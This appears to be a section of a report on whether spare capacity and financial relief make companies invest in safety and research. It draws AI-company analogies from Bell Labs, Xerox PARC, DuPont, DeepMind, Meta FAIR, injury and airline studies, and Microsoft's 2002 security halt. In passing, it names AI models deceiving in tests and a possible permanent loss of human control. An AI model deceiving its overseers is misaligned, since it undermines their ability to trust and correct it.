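These studies concern factories, engineering departments and laboratory volunteers, so they apply to AI companies only by analogy. Repenning and Sterman expect a capability trap to be more likely when improvement takes longer to pay off, when more changes happen in the meantime, and when staff and equipment are busier. Safety research at a frontier company seems to meet all three conditions. It may take years to show that a new method is useful, and by then the company has replaced its models several times. Chips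 are also scarce, so few are idle and available for experiments.

The firefighting model resembles Jan Leike's account of how ChatGPT's success drew OpenAI staff into improving current models. If companies neglect research on why models misbehave, each new model may need more last-minute fixes, and the people who could have done that research will be busy making them.

But one part of the capability trap fits AI companies much less well. A factory that skips maintenance eventually produces less, so its managers have a reason to start again. An AI company could neglect safety research for years and still launch on time, because the harm might come much later or fall on people outside the company. Better maintenance also frees up hours that a plant can reinvest, whereas a method for detecting deception in some future model may save nobody any time this year. Safety research that makes current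 products more reliable can save enough time to make up for the time spent on it, but a company has to keep providing resources for the rest.

The assumption that workers don't mind which task they do is also doubtful, since many safety researchers chose the work for its own sake. A researcher who would give up $50 to spend an hour on safety instead of product work would turn down a bonus of $30 an hour for product work but accept one of $60. Such researchers will probably use free time for safety without being told to. They are also less likely to lose interest when results are slow, since the work itself is part of their reward.

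Their commitment protects their own hours better than it protects the other things they need, such as the chips that OpenAI's executives refused to give the Superalignment team. People who care about the work may also leave if they can't do it properly, as many of OpenAI's long-term safety staff did in 2024. Their departure creates another capability trap, because the company loses the experience it would need to make good use of spare time later.

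## Research laboratories in large companies, from Bell Labs to DeepMind

Large companies have sometimes separated research from urgent work by giving it its own laboratory. A few of these laboratories had steady funding for decades and made discoveries that changed industries. They are some of the best evidence that a company can use spare capacity to produce new knowledge. Most of them later lost much of their freedom, usually when the parent company faced stronger competition.

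### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly all of the US telephone network, known as the Bell System. Its regional companies handled local calls, Western Electric made the equipment, and from 1925 Bell Telephone Laboratories did the research.

Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs' research. For central services, which included research, the regional companies gave AT&T about 2.5 percent of what they billed. In 1982 they paid $464.5 million for basic research and systems engineering. Regulators let AT&T recover such costs through telephone prices, so the research took little from its profits. In Physics Today, the historian Michael Riordan credits this assured income for the freedom Bell Labs could give its best scientists.

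The fee worked much like a reserved share, and it grew with the business, unlike the compute in OpenAI's pledge. Bell Labs did not have to compete with product teams for the money every quarter.

Most of the staff at Bell Labs were not free to study whatever they liked. In 1979, Western Electric's payments for specific designs made up 60 percent of the budget. Even basic research usually began with something the network needed. Managers wanted a replacement for vacuum tubes, which burned out, and for mechanical switches, which were slow. After an early semiconductor amplifier failed, John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the material's surface had caused the failure. Managers encouraged Bardeen and Walter Brattain to study those electrons and left them to work on the problem for more than a year. In November 1947, an unexpected result led the two to the first transistor.

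*Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (National Academies, 2006) notes that AT&T adopted some of the technologies it funded at Bell Labs very slowly and others not at all, because a monopoly had little need to improve its services quickly. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Butler, 2010) argues that AT&T could afford the research partly because it could delay disruptive inventions until they were sure to be profitable.

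Other firms were often keener to build on a laboratory's inventions than the company that owned it. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* compares those patents with similar ones from other companies and finds that the settlement led to more follow-on inventions. This did not happen in telephone equipment, where AT&T still dominated.

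A second antitrust case ended the arrangement. In January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 regional companies, which held three-quarters of the Bell System's assets according to American Heritage. The fee ended too, and AT&T now paid for Bell Labs as an ordinary corporate expense. The regional companies set up their own research organisation and could buy equipment from AT&T's rivals. Work at Bell Labs sped up, and more of it had to help AT&T compete.

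Basic research at Bell Labs continued for a time after the break-up. Steven Chu did his experiments on cooling atoms with lasers there in 1985, work that later won a Nobel Prize. But AT&T transferred most of the laboratories to Lucent, a new equipment company, in 1996, and by 2008 Lucent's successor was withdrawing from basic physics. Someone checking a year or two after the break-up could easily have concluded that losing the fee had made no difference.

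### Copier profits and Xerox PARC

Xerox also had a monopoly, on plain-paper copiers in the 1960s, but it rested on patents and was never going to last as long. In 1970 the company used some of the profits to open the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), partly because its leaders worried that computers would replace paper.

Researchers at Xerox PARC had money, few deadlines and a broad assignment to invent the office of the future. By 1973 they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display, and they soon linked Altos through Ethernet, which they had also invented. Xerox did not sell a comparable office computer until 1981, when it released the Star for about $16,000. Few customers bought it. Apple, whose engineers had visited PARC in 1979, had far more success with similar ideas in the Macintosh.

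Xerox did profit from one PARC invention, the laser printer, which earned it many times what the laboratory had cost. A laser printer is essentially a copier that takes its image from a computer. Xerox's factories could already build one, and its sales staff already visited the customers who wanted one. The Alto needed new factories, software and salespeople, and the managers who could have provided them had copier targets to meet.

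PARC's distance from the rest of Xerox probably helped its researchers explore and made it harder for them to find anyone to take over their work. A safety laboratory could have the same difficulty if the engineers who train the company's models have no time to try its methods.

Xerox's protection from competition weakened in 1975, when US regulators made it license its copier patents. Japanese firms took much of the market over the following years. PARC survived, but in 2002 Xerox made it a separate subsidiary that had to find paying clients, and in 2023 it donated the centre to the research institute SRI.

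### Walter Shewhart and the control chart

Walter Shewhart's work is closer to safety research than the new products Bell Labs and PARC are famous for, because it was about making existing products fail less often. Shewhart, a physicist, joined the inspection department of Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in 1918. Industrial quality work then meant examining finished goods and removing defective ones, according to MacTutor's *Walter Andrew Shewhart*.

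In May 1924 Shewhart's boss, George Edwards, mentioned that the company needed a better inspection report that gave accurate information at a glance. Within days Shewhart answered with a memo proposing a chart to show whether changes in the percentage of defective equipment were "significant". Hunter reproduces the memo in *The First Control Chart*.

The idea is that some variation is only chance. If a process normally produces a fraction *p* of defective parts and an inspector checks *n* of them, the fraction the inspector finds will vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

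√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a process has 2 percent defects and is checked in samples of 400 parts, the standard deviation of the sample defect rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/400), or 0.7 percent. Control charts usually set their limits three standard deviations either side of the average, so the upper limit here is 4.1 percent. A sample with 14 defective parts (3.5 percent) looks bad but is within the range of chance, while one with 20 (5 percent) is over the limit, and somebody should look for a cause. Chance alone would push only about one sample in 300 over the limit.

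A plant without such a chart can make its parts less uniform by correcting every error. Even when a machine is set correctly, its parts vary slightly at random. If the operator resets it after every part to cancel the last error, each new part carries its own random error plus the correction for the previous one. The variance doubles, so the standard deviation of the parts' sizes rises by about 41 percent.

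Shewhart had already written 44 pages of statistical theory earlier in 1924, before Edwards brought him a practical problem, according to Managers-Net. They drew on the movement of alpha particles and the dimensions of human skulls, and barely mentioned Western Electric's products. A department with no time to spare would probably not have let him write them. Edwards's urgent request then led him to turn the theory into a tool.

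This was research as well as quality work, because the method applies to any repeated process. Shewhart's colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the theory of how many items to inspect before accepting a batch. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Shewhart's 1931 book shaped later statistical work on manufacturing.

AT&T had an unusually strong reason to support this research. It owned the telephones in its customers' homes as well as the network, so it paid for the repair when a part failed.

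### DuPont's Haskell Laboratory

The chemical company DuPont began making dyes on a large scale during the First World War, when German supplies stopped. By the early 1930s workers at its New Jersey dye plant were developing bladder tumours. The company's medical director, George Gehrmann, reported 25 cases among 532 workers given bladder examinations. The suspected causes were three chemicals used to make dyes, including beta-naphthylamine and benzidine.

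German doctors had linked dye work to bladder tumours decades before DuPont's workers developed them, and around 1930 Wilhelm Hueper, a German-trained pathologist in Philadelphia, had warned the company to expect cases. Once they appeared, DuPont treated the workers and began to enclose its production equipment. On Gehrmann's recommendation, it also built a laboratory of industrial toxicology, which opened near Wilmington, Delaware, in 1935 and was named after the former executive Harry Haskell.

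A pressing problem clearly produced this laboratory. DuPont had the money, but it had also had the money before the tumours appeared.

Hueper joined the laboratory and gave beta-naphthylamine to dogs, which developed bladder tumours. He and two colleagues published the results in 1938. The finding was important because earlier experiments on other animals had failed to show that the chemical caused bladder cancer.

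By then DuPont had dismissed Hueper. In his later account, he visited the plant and found the beta-naphthylamine building suspiciously clean, and a worker told him that staff had cleaned it for his visit. He asked to see the benzidine building, which they had not prepared, and found white dust everywhere. He complained in writing to the head of the company, was never allowed back into the buildings, and lost his job in 1937. This is one side of a bitter dispute, but DuPont undoubtedly went on making beta-naphthylamine until the 1950s.

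*Study of the Dupont Chambers Works Plant bladder cancer screening program* (Mason, 1984) describes a screening programme that began in 1954 and covered 1,901 men who had probably been exposed to beta-naphthylamine or benzidine. Doctors diagnosed 316 cases of bladder cancer. Some of those men must have worked with the chemicals before anyone had tested them on dogs, so DuPont could not have prevented every case by acting on Hueper's results.

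Hueper later wrote the first textbook on occupational cancer, published in 1942, according to *Discovering Environmental Cancer* (1997). DuPont continued to study its chemicals but did not always share what it learned. By 1955 it knew that another of them, ortho-toluidine, caused bladder cancer in laboratory animals, and it protected its own workers. But it did not warn customers such as the tyre maker Goodyear until 1977, the Center for Public Integrity reports.

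Shewhart's findings saved his employer money, while Hueper's implied that his employer should stop making a profitable chemical. That probably explains why the companies treated them differently better than how much slack each man had. An AI company might likewise welcome research that makes its models more reliable but be much less receptive to a finding that it should not release one.

### The decline of corporate science

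Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, studied large companies from 1980 to 2006. They counted the scientific papers that company researchers published. They also estimated the value of each firm's science and patents from what investors and buyers paid for firms. Companies in a range of industries published fewer papers over the period. The value of their scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents stayed about the same.

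Companies also spent a growing share of their R&D budgets on development rather than research. In the US National Science Foundation's surveys, basic and applied research fell from about 30 percent of companies' R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015. Total R&D spending grew over the same period, so the smaller share does not mean that companies cut research spending by a third.

Arora and colleagues think it unlikely that changes in publication practices, such as greater secrecy, explain most of the decline. Inventors still drew on science, but firms seem to have gained less from doing it themselves. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, connected the decline with globalization and with firms narrowing their range of businesses. A company in twenty industries is more likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery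 than one that makes only copiers.

Life-science companies with substantial research kept publishing at nearly their old rate despite the wider decline. A drug company has to understand how its product works in the body and show regulators that it is safe, so it could not sell anything without a good deal of its science. AI companies face no comparable requirement in most places, though new laws could change that.

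Many firms came to rely on universities and start-ups for new ideas. An essay in Caixin (2019) argues that this has worked less well than people hoped, because university research tends to produce insights that still need a lot of development. It also argues that companies' rush to hire machine-learning experts was unlikely to revive corporate research. It predicts that quick gains, such as better-targeted advertising, would temporarily hide how hard it is for profit-seeking firms to manage long-term work.

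That was too pessimistic about invention. Within a few years, corporate laboratories had produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the large language models behind today's chatbots. The pessimism may still prove justified for long-term research that does not lead to a product.

### Famous laboratories are survivors

Bell Labs, like the Post-it Note, is famous because it succeeded. By 1940 American companies had around 2,000 research laboratories, most of them now forgotten outside their industries. Some of those probably also had generous budgets and patient managers. If 1,000 laboratories had a lot of freedom and ten became famous, a history of only those ten would make freedom seem to lead reliably to success, when it did so one percent of the time. The same applies to Shewhart, whose 44 pages of theory would be a curiosity if nothing had come of his memo.

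Choosing laboratories for their fame also exaggerates their later decline. A laboratory usually becomes famous after an exceptional run, and its next twenty years will probably look worse whatever happens to its funding. Bell Labs might have produced fewer Nobel Prizes after 1984 even if AT&T had kept its monopoly.

These histories are still good evidence of how the funding worked, because that is a matter of record whether or not the laboratory succeeded. The work of Arora and colleagues avoids part of the problem by covering large firms in many industries instead of a few admired ones. It supports the claim that companies withdrew from science, but it does not show that more slack would have kept them in it.

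At Bell Labs, the loss of the monopoly and the loss of money came together, so their effects are hard to separate. Recent changes at Google DeepMind and Meta are useful for comparison because their parent companies stayed rich while competition grew.

### Google DeepMind

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and supported it largely from advertising profits. For years its parent company, Alphabet, listed DeepMind among its "Other Bets", businesses it expected to take longer to produce results. Fortune (2023) reported that in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Alphabet moved DeepMind into general corporate costs to reflect its use in other products. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

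Publishing research at DeepMind became harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that some papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's.

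If that is accurate, it matters more for safety than for most subjects, because much safety research shows how models fail, and a rule against publishing embarrassing results would cover much of it. Researchers in such a company could have all the time and chips they needed and still add little to what outsiders know. DuPont's silence about ortho-toluidine is an extreme example.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold. Most of the original authors had changed jobs within the previous year, some moving to Gemini, Google's main AI model, and others to projects such as nuclear fusion and genomics. Almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, as saying that the lab's strategy of focusing on "grand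 challenges" had "evolved". DeepMind now also wants to build general systems that help scientists with many problems.

Outside scientists were less troubled than the headlines suggested. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* quotes Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose work helped lay the foundations for AlphaFold: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" DeepMind said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. It has kept publishing science, and in September 2026 it released predictions of the effects of all nine billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome.

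A bigger change came in August, when Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and told staff that his main focus was delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left the same day to start a public benefit corporation, which he said could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

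Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Another said that Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Google disputed much of this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said the change would give Hassabis more time for science and the long-term future of AI.

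DeepMind's difficulty was competition rather than money. Pichai praised the earnings of Search, YouTube and Google's cloud business in his message, but DeepMind no longer had the comfort of having no close rival. Even taking the lead did not restore that comfort. Google's Gemini 3 briefly beat all of its competitors in late 2025, yet some of the AlphaFold researchers apparently moved to other work that year. A lead of a few months may be too short for managers to treat as relief from competition.

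Google has also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Critics fear that the team will lose access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The move need not reduce the number of people working on safety, but Hueper's experience at DuPont suggests that it matters a great deal whether they can still enter the building where the work happens.

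### Meta's FAIR

Facebook, now Meta, founded its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Advertising revenue paid for the laboratory, and its researchers published freely.

After ChatGPT came out, Meta built its main models in a product group separate from FAIR, its research lab. In April 2025, former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death". More than half of the 14 people who wrote the paper on Llama, Meta's first big language model, had left. LeCun instead called it a new beginning, in which FAIR would concentrate on long-term goals.

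In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved FAIR and the product teams into a new superintelligence division. According to a Verge report carried by techyes, Alexandr Wang, who led the division, then wrote that FAIR would be "an innovation engine" whose ideas would go into the models trained by a smaller group called TBD Lab.

That October Meta cut about 600 jobs at FAIR and in its AI product and infrastructure teams. It spared TBD Lab and kept hiring for it (Associated Press, *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025)). The cuts removed about a sixth of the division's staff, leaving just under 3,000 people. Wang wrote in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing" (Fortune (2025)). In the terms of slack research, Meta was deliberately removing absorbed slack.

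Meta had promised to invest $72 billion in AI in 2025. Its research lab, FAIR, had been competing with the product teams for computing resources, people familiar with the matter told CNBC, according to R&D World. Despite the spending, FAIR did not win that competition. By November Yann LeCun was planning to leave and start a company to work on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, which he had said might take a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025).

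LeCun had long argued that language models would never reach human-level reasoning, so Meta's leaders may have cut FAIR partly because they thought its research was on the wrong track. Some staff also considered the AI unit bloated. But Meta narrowed its research when it fell behind even though it had more money than almost any other company, which suggests that a lack of money was not what held back long-term work there.

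FAIR was not mainly a safety laboratory, and Meta has since tried to hire safety experts from outside. In late June 2026 it hired specialists from Virtue AI, a safety start-up, including the founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. They were gone about three months later, according to a South Korean report, 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. The company blamed a clash of working styles and said its superintelligence division was still working on safety and alignment. By comparison, Bardeen and Brattain at Bell Labs had more than a year to study electrons on a surface before they produced a result.

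## Whether companies with more money become safer: workplace injuries and airlines

Google and Meta had plenty of money when they narrowed their research, but two companies are too few to show how money usually affects safety. Economists have studied this in thousands of firms, using injury and accident records that governments collect. Their studies are the most direct evidence outside AI on whether companies become safer when financial pressure eases.

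### Debt, windfalls and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. The average workplace had about four injuries a year per 100 employees.

Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in different years and allowed for trends in each industry and state. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate rose the next year by 5.6 percent of the average. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself, so it may reflect other differences between firms.

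Firms don't take on debt at random, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, and they brought back $312 billion. In 2007 credit markets froze, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due soon after. Swings in the oil price changed how much oil producers could spend on their workplaces outside the oil business.

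Injuries fell after the gains and rose after the losses. In the tax and oil tests, the effect was larger at firms with a lot of debt. A change in cash flow equal to 14.6 percent of a firm's assets changed injuries by an estimated 8.4 to 11.9 percent of the average rate. Few windfalls are that large. The foreign profits came to about 4 percent of assets, so the tax holiday reduced injuries by only about 2.4 percent.

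Each test has weaknesses. Injury rates at the workplaces most exposed to the credit freeze were already following a different trend, and the oil test covered only 19 oil-producing firms. But any other explanation would have to fit all three events.

Cohn and Wardlaw think that firms short of cash cut safety spending because its return is slow and hard for managers to measure. The Safety Mag quotes Wardlaw as saying "you often end up servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Most of the spending at risk is on ordinary precautions, such as training, supervision and replacing worn parts. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety also worsens when a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs.

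An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it did not account for lasting differences between firms. A firm can also save money in ways that injure people without breaking any rule.

### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether profits in one year predicted accidents in the next at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was 7.4 percent lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Accidents include any serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft.

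This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. Good management is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, since a consistently well-run airline would be profitable and safe throughout.

The effect seemed to depend on airline size. At airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. At the six largest airlines, it made no clear difference. Accidents were too rare for Rose to be sure that the groups differed, so she also looked at incidents, which are hazards short of an accident. Small airlines reported 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents for each extra point of margin, while large ones reported more. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, so the large ones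 may just have reported incidents more thoroughly.

Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow or draw on reserves in a bad year, and that federal inspectors may watch them more closely. Either would keep their safety spending steady. Frontier AI companies can raise money at least as easily as a large airline but have been inspected far less. If large airlines kept their safety spending steady because they had access to money, another funding round would probably do little for safety at a company like Anthropic.

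Most later studies agree with Rose. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) studied 110 airlines from 26 countries and found fewer accidents at those that were more profitable or spent more on maintenance. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) found the same link between profits and accidents among 372 airlines. The two studies share an author and cover many of the same years, so they are not fully independent.

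However, *Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, mentions a 1986 study by Golbe that found no significant relationship between airlines' profits and safety, though Rose thought that such early samples were too small to detect one. It also cites Noronha and Singal's suggestion that airlines can raise short-term profits by spending less on safety, so high profits in a given year could be a sign of lower safety spending.

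### Companies close to a target

Peter Madsen thinks earlier researchers disagreed because they looked for a straight-line relationship between profit and safety. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, he found that accidents were most likely when airlines were close to their profit targets. The likelihood fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that an airline was above or below its target. An airline just short of its target can still reach it by cutting costs, but a small saving does little for an airline far below.

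The pattern also appears in other industries. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared US firms that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group had about 12 percent more injuries, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Within that group, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending and where employees had produced more.

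Analysts can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may therefore push managers to take risks to meet a forecast, but also make those risks harder to hide.

If AI companies behave similarly, more money would improve safety less when a company is slightly behind a rival or its launch schedule, because saving a little time could still let it catch up.

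### When money comes with more work

Cohn and Wardlaw studied cases in which firms gained or lost cash without much change in demand for their products. Cash and demand often rise together. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated the two by studying US metal mines from 1983 to 2015. A mine's revenue depends on world metal prices, which no single US mine can influence. A higher price gives the mine more money for safety, but the mine also gives up more revenue for each hour of production lost to training or repairs.

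The second effect was stronger. A 10 percent rise in the price of a mine's metal led to about 1.5 percent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. Routine inspections also found about 1.3 percent more violations of safety rules. Injuries increased among experienced miners as well as new ones, so hiring beginners does not fully explain the result.

Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose owners also mined other metals. When the price of those other metals rose by 10 percent, the owner had more money to share among its mines, and the injury rate at the mine being studied fell by about 0.2 percent, even though production there was worth no more. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly, because only part of the other mines' extra profit would have reached that mine.

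A rise in the price of a mine's own output also did about twice as much harm at mines owned by multi-mine companies as at standalone mines. The difference is only marginally significant, but the researchers expected it. Mines in multi-mine companies were probably less short of cash to begin with, so they gained less from the extra money, but they had the same incentive to produce more.

For AI companies, money usually comes with more work. Revenue grows because demand for the models rises, which also makes the chips and engineers that could serve customers more valuable. Investors who pay for a larger model expect the company to build it. A donation reserved for safety would be closer to the profits from another mine, because it would bring in money without adding demand for the models.

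### What makes safety worth paying for

In the model by Charles and colleagues, a company buys safety equipment until the next item costs as much as it would save in accidents. Extra money helps because it makes the equipment cheaper to finance. Suppose that *N* machine guards prevent √*N* accidents a year in a factory, an accident costs the company *c*, and a guard costs *r* a year. The company buys guards until

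*c*/(2√*N*) = *r*

The left side is what one more guard saves. The table shows what happens when easier finance cuts the cost of a guard from $1,250 to $1,000.

| Cost of an accident to the company | Cost of a guard | Guards | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,250 | 1,600 | 40 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 2,500 | 50 |
| $10,000 | $1,250 | 16 | 4 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 25 | 5 |

In an example with invented numbers, the same financial relief prevents ten more accidents if the company bears most of the cost of each, but only one more if others do. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that an injury actually costs a firm $99,000.

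US employers bear much of the cost of an injury through insurance premiums, lost production and the higher wages that people demand for dangerous work. Firms seem to protect safety better where injuries cost them more. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between injuries and just meeting a forecast was weaker in states where injuries raised workers' compensation costs more. It was also weaker in heavily unionised industries and in firms with many government contracts, which they can lose because of a poor safety record.

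An AI company also loses customers if its models behave badly in everyday use. But insurers base premiums largely on past claims, and there are no past claims for a permanent loss of human control over AI. Liability is limited too, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the company would bear only a small part of the harm from the worst disasters.

Inspectors can make up for some of this. Fardnia and colleagues found better airline safety in countries with strong law enforcement and stricter regulation. An aviation inspector can check whether an airline replaced a part on schedule, and an inspector at an AI company could check whether the company ran a required test or protected its model weights. But an inspector can't penalise a company for failing to make a discovery, so a rule about safety research would have to cover resources, such as a minimum share of compute.

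Managers are also more likely to pay for safety when they can see it working. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had 353 employees, which implies about 15 injuries a year, so a manager could soon tell whether a major change had helped. The airlines in Rose's data averaged 1.3 accidents a year and one fatal accident every six years. AI safety researchers want to prevent some disasters that have never happened. They can count lesser failures, such as deception in tests, much as airlines count incidents. But a company with more money for testing may find more failures even if its models are improving.

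The largest difference from AI companies is that factories and airlines usually know what to buy. A factory can order a machine guard and an airline can schedule more maintenance. No supplier offers a method that reliably detects deception in models much more capable than today's, and a manager can't calculate how much harm one more researcher would prevent. AI companies do know of some precautions, such as protecting model weights and screening dangerous requests. Extra money could well strengthen these, provided it doesn't also bring more urgent work.

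### Known precautions and new knowledge

These studies support the idea that financial relief can lead to more maintenance, training and other familiar precautions, but they don't test whether it leads to safety research. In the mining study, the benefit of other mines' profits appeared within a quarter, with no further effect in the next three quarters. A company can replace worn equipment in a quarter, but it can rarely invent better equipment that quickly.

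Airlines also get much of their new safety technology from other companies, by buying newer aircraft. In one version of Rose's analysis, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year for reasons other than profits and operating conditions. That compounds to a fall of roughly 87 percent from 1957 to 1986, far more than the effect of a good year's profits. Better technology explains part of that decline, as do changes in regulation and air traffic control.

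Rose's main estimates leave out anything that changed for all airlines in the same year, because she wanted to isolate the effect of each airline's profits. Cohn and Wardlaw also leave out changes that affected a whole industry. If a profitable airline had paid for research that soon made every airline safer, neither method would have shown the improvement as an effect of that airline's profits.

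## Microsoft's halt to Windows development for security in 2002

In early 2002, Microsoft executives ordered a halt to normal work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 engineers searched it for flaws that attackers could exploit. All of the freed staff time went to security, whereas in the studies of workplaces and airlines, firms had more money and their managers decided how much of it to spend on safety.

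### The worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In July 2001 one named Code Red infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, followed a week after the September 11 attacks. Both used flaws in Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft's reputation was at an all-time low after Nimda, according to Redmond Magazine's *10 Years of Trust* (2012). In a collection of staff memories that Microsoft published in 2022, the security engineer Michael Howard recalled that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS.

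In early 2000, Microsoft had set up a team to remove such flaws. Howard, who worked on it, wrote that helping one group of developers at a time went well but could never cover the whole company. Money was not the obstacle, since Microsoft was earning more than $1.5 billion a quarter by mid-2002. The company had been rich for years, but it stopped Windows development for security only after customers began to lose patience.

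In late 2001, before the Windows halt, the developers of .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building and running software, stopped all other work until they were satisfied with its security. That halt involved between one and two thousand people, and one for Windows would involve close to nine thousand. Glenn Pittaway, a Microsoft manager, said that colleagues at first thought doing the same with Windows was "a ridiculous idea" (SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*), but senior managers approved a plan in December.

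Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent his memo on "trustworthy computing" to all staff on January 15, 2002. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces it in full. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". He argued partly on commercial grounds, saying that customers would not use great features in software they did not trust. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the first two because it came from the top of the company.

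### Two months of searching

In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 staff to write secure code, filling a 950-person room ten times. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that everyone who worked on Windows turned to security full time on February 1.

The engineers started with threat models. For each part of Windows, a team listed what the software had to protect, how an attacker could reach it, and what harm could follow. The team then chose a defence against each threat and used the results to decide which code to check first. For example, the engineers gave top priority to Microsoft's sample code, even though it never ran as part of Windows, because other companies copied it into their own programs and would copy any flaws with it. Threat models helped the engineers find half of the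 bugs they identified, according to a feature that Microsoft (2003) published before it launched Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to benefit from the halt.

Engineers also reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could switch off. A developer had to sign off on every file so that Microsoft could later investigate why a flaw had got through. By the end of March, the engineers had changed some designs and begun to fix the problems they had found. They made the remaining repairs after returning to their normal schedule, so they spent the two months mainly finding problems.

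Microsoft's accounts of the effort differ. The earliest is a July 2002 email from Gates to customers, archived on the mailing list of KCLUG (2002), a Linux users' group. A fact sheet that Microsoft (2003) issued for the launch gives the largest numbers.

| Account | People | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, July 2002 | More than 8,500 engineers stopped work | Nearly twice the planned 30 days | More than $100 million |
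| Microsoft feature, April 14, 2003 | More than 11,000 engineers stopped work | 10 weeks | Not given |
| Microsoft fact sheet, April 23, 2003 | More than 13,000 staff trained | Not given | More than $200 million |

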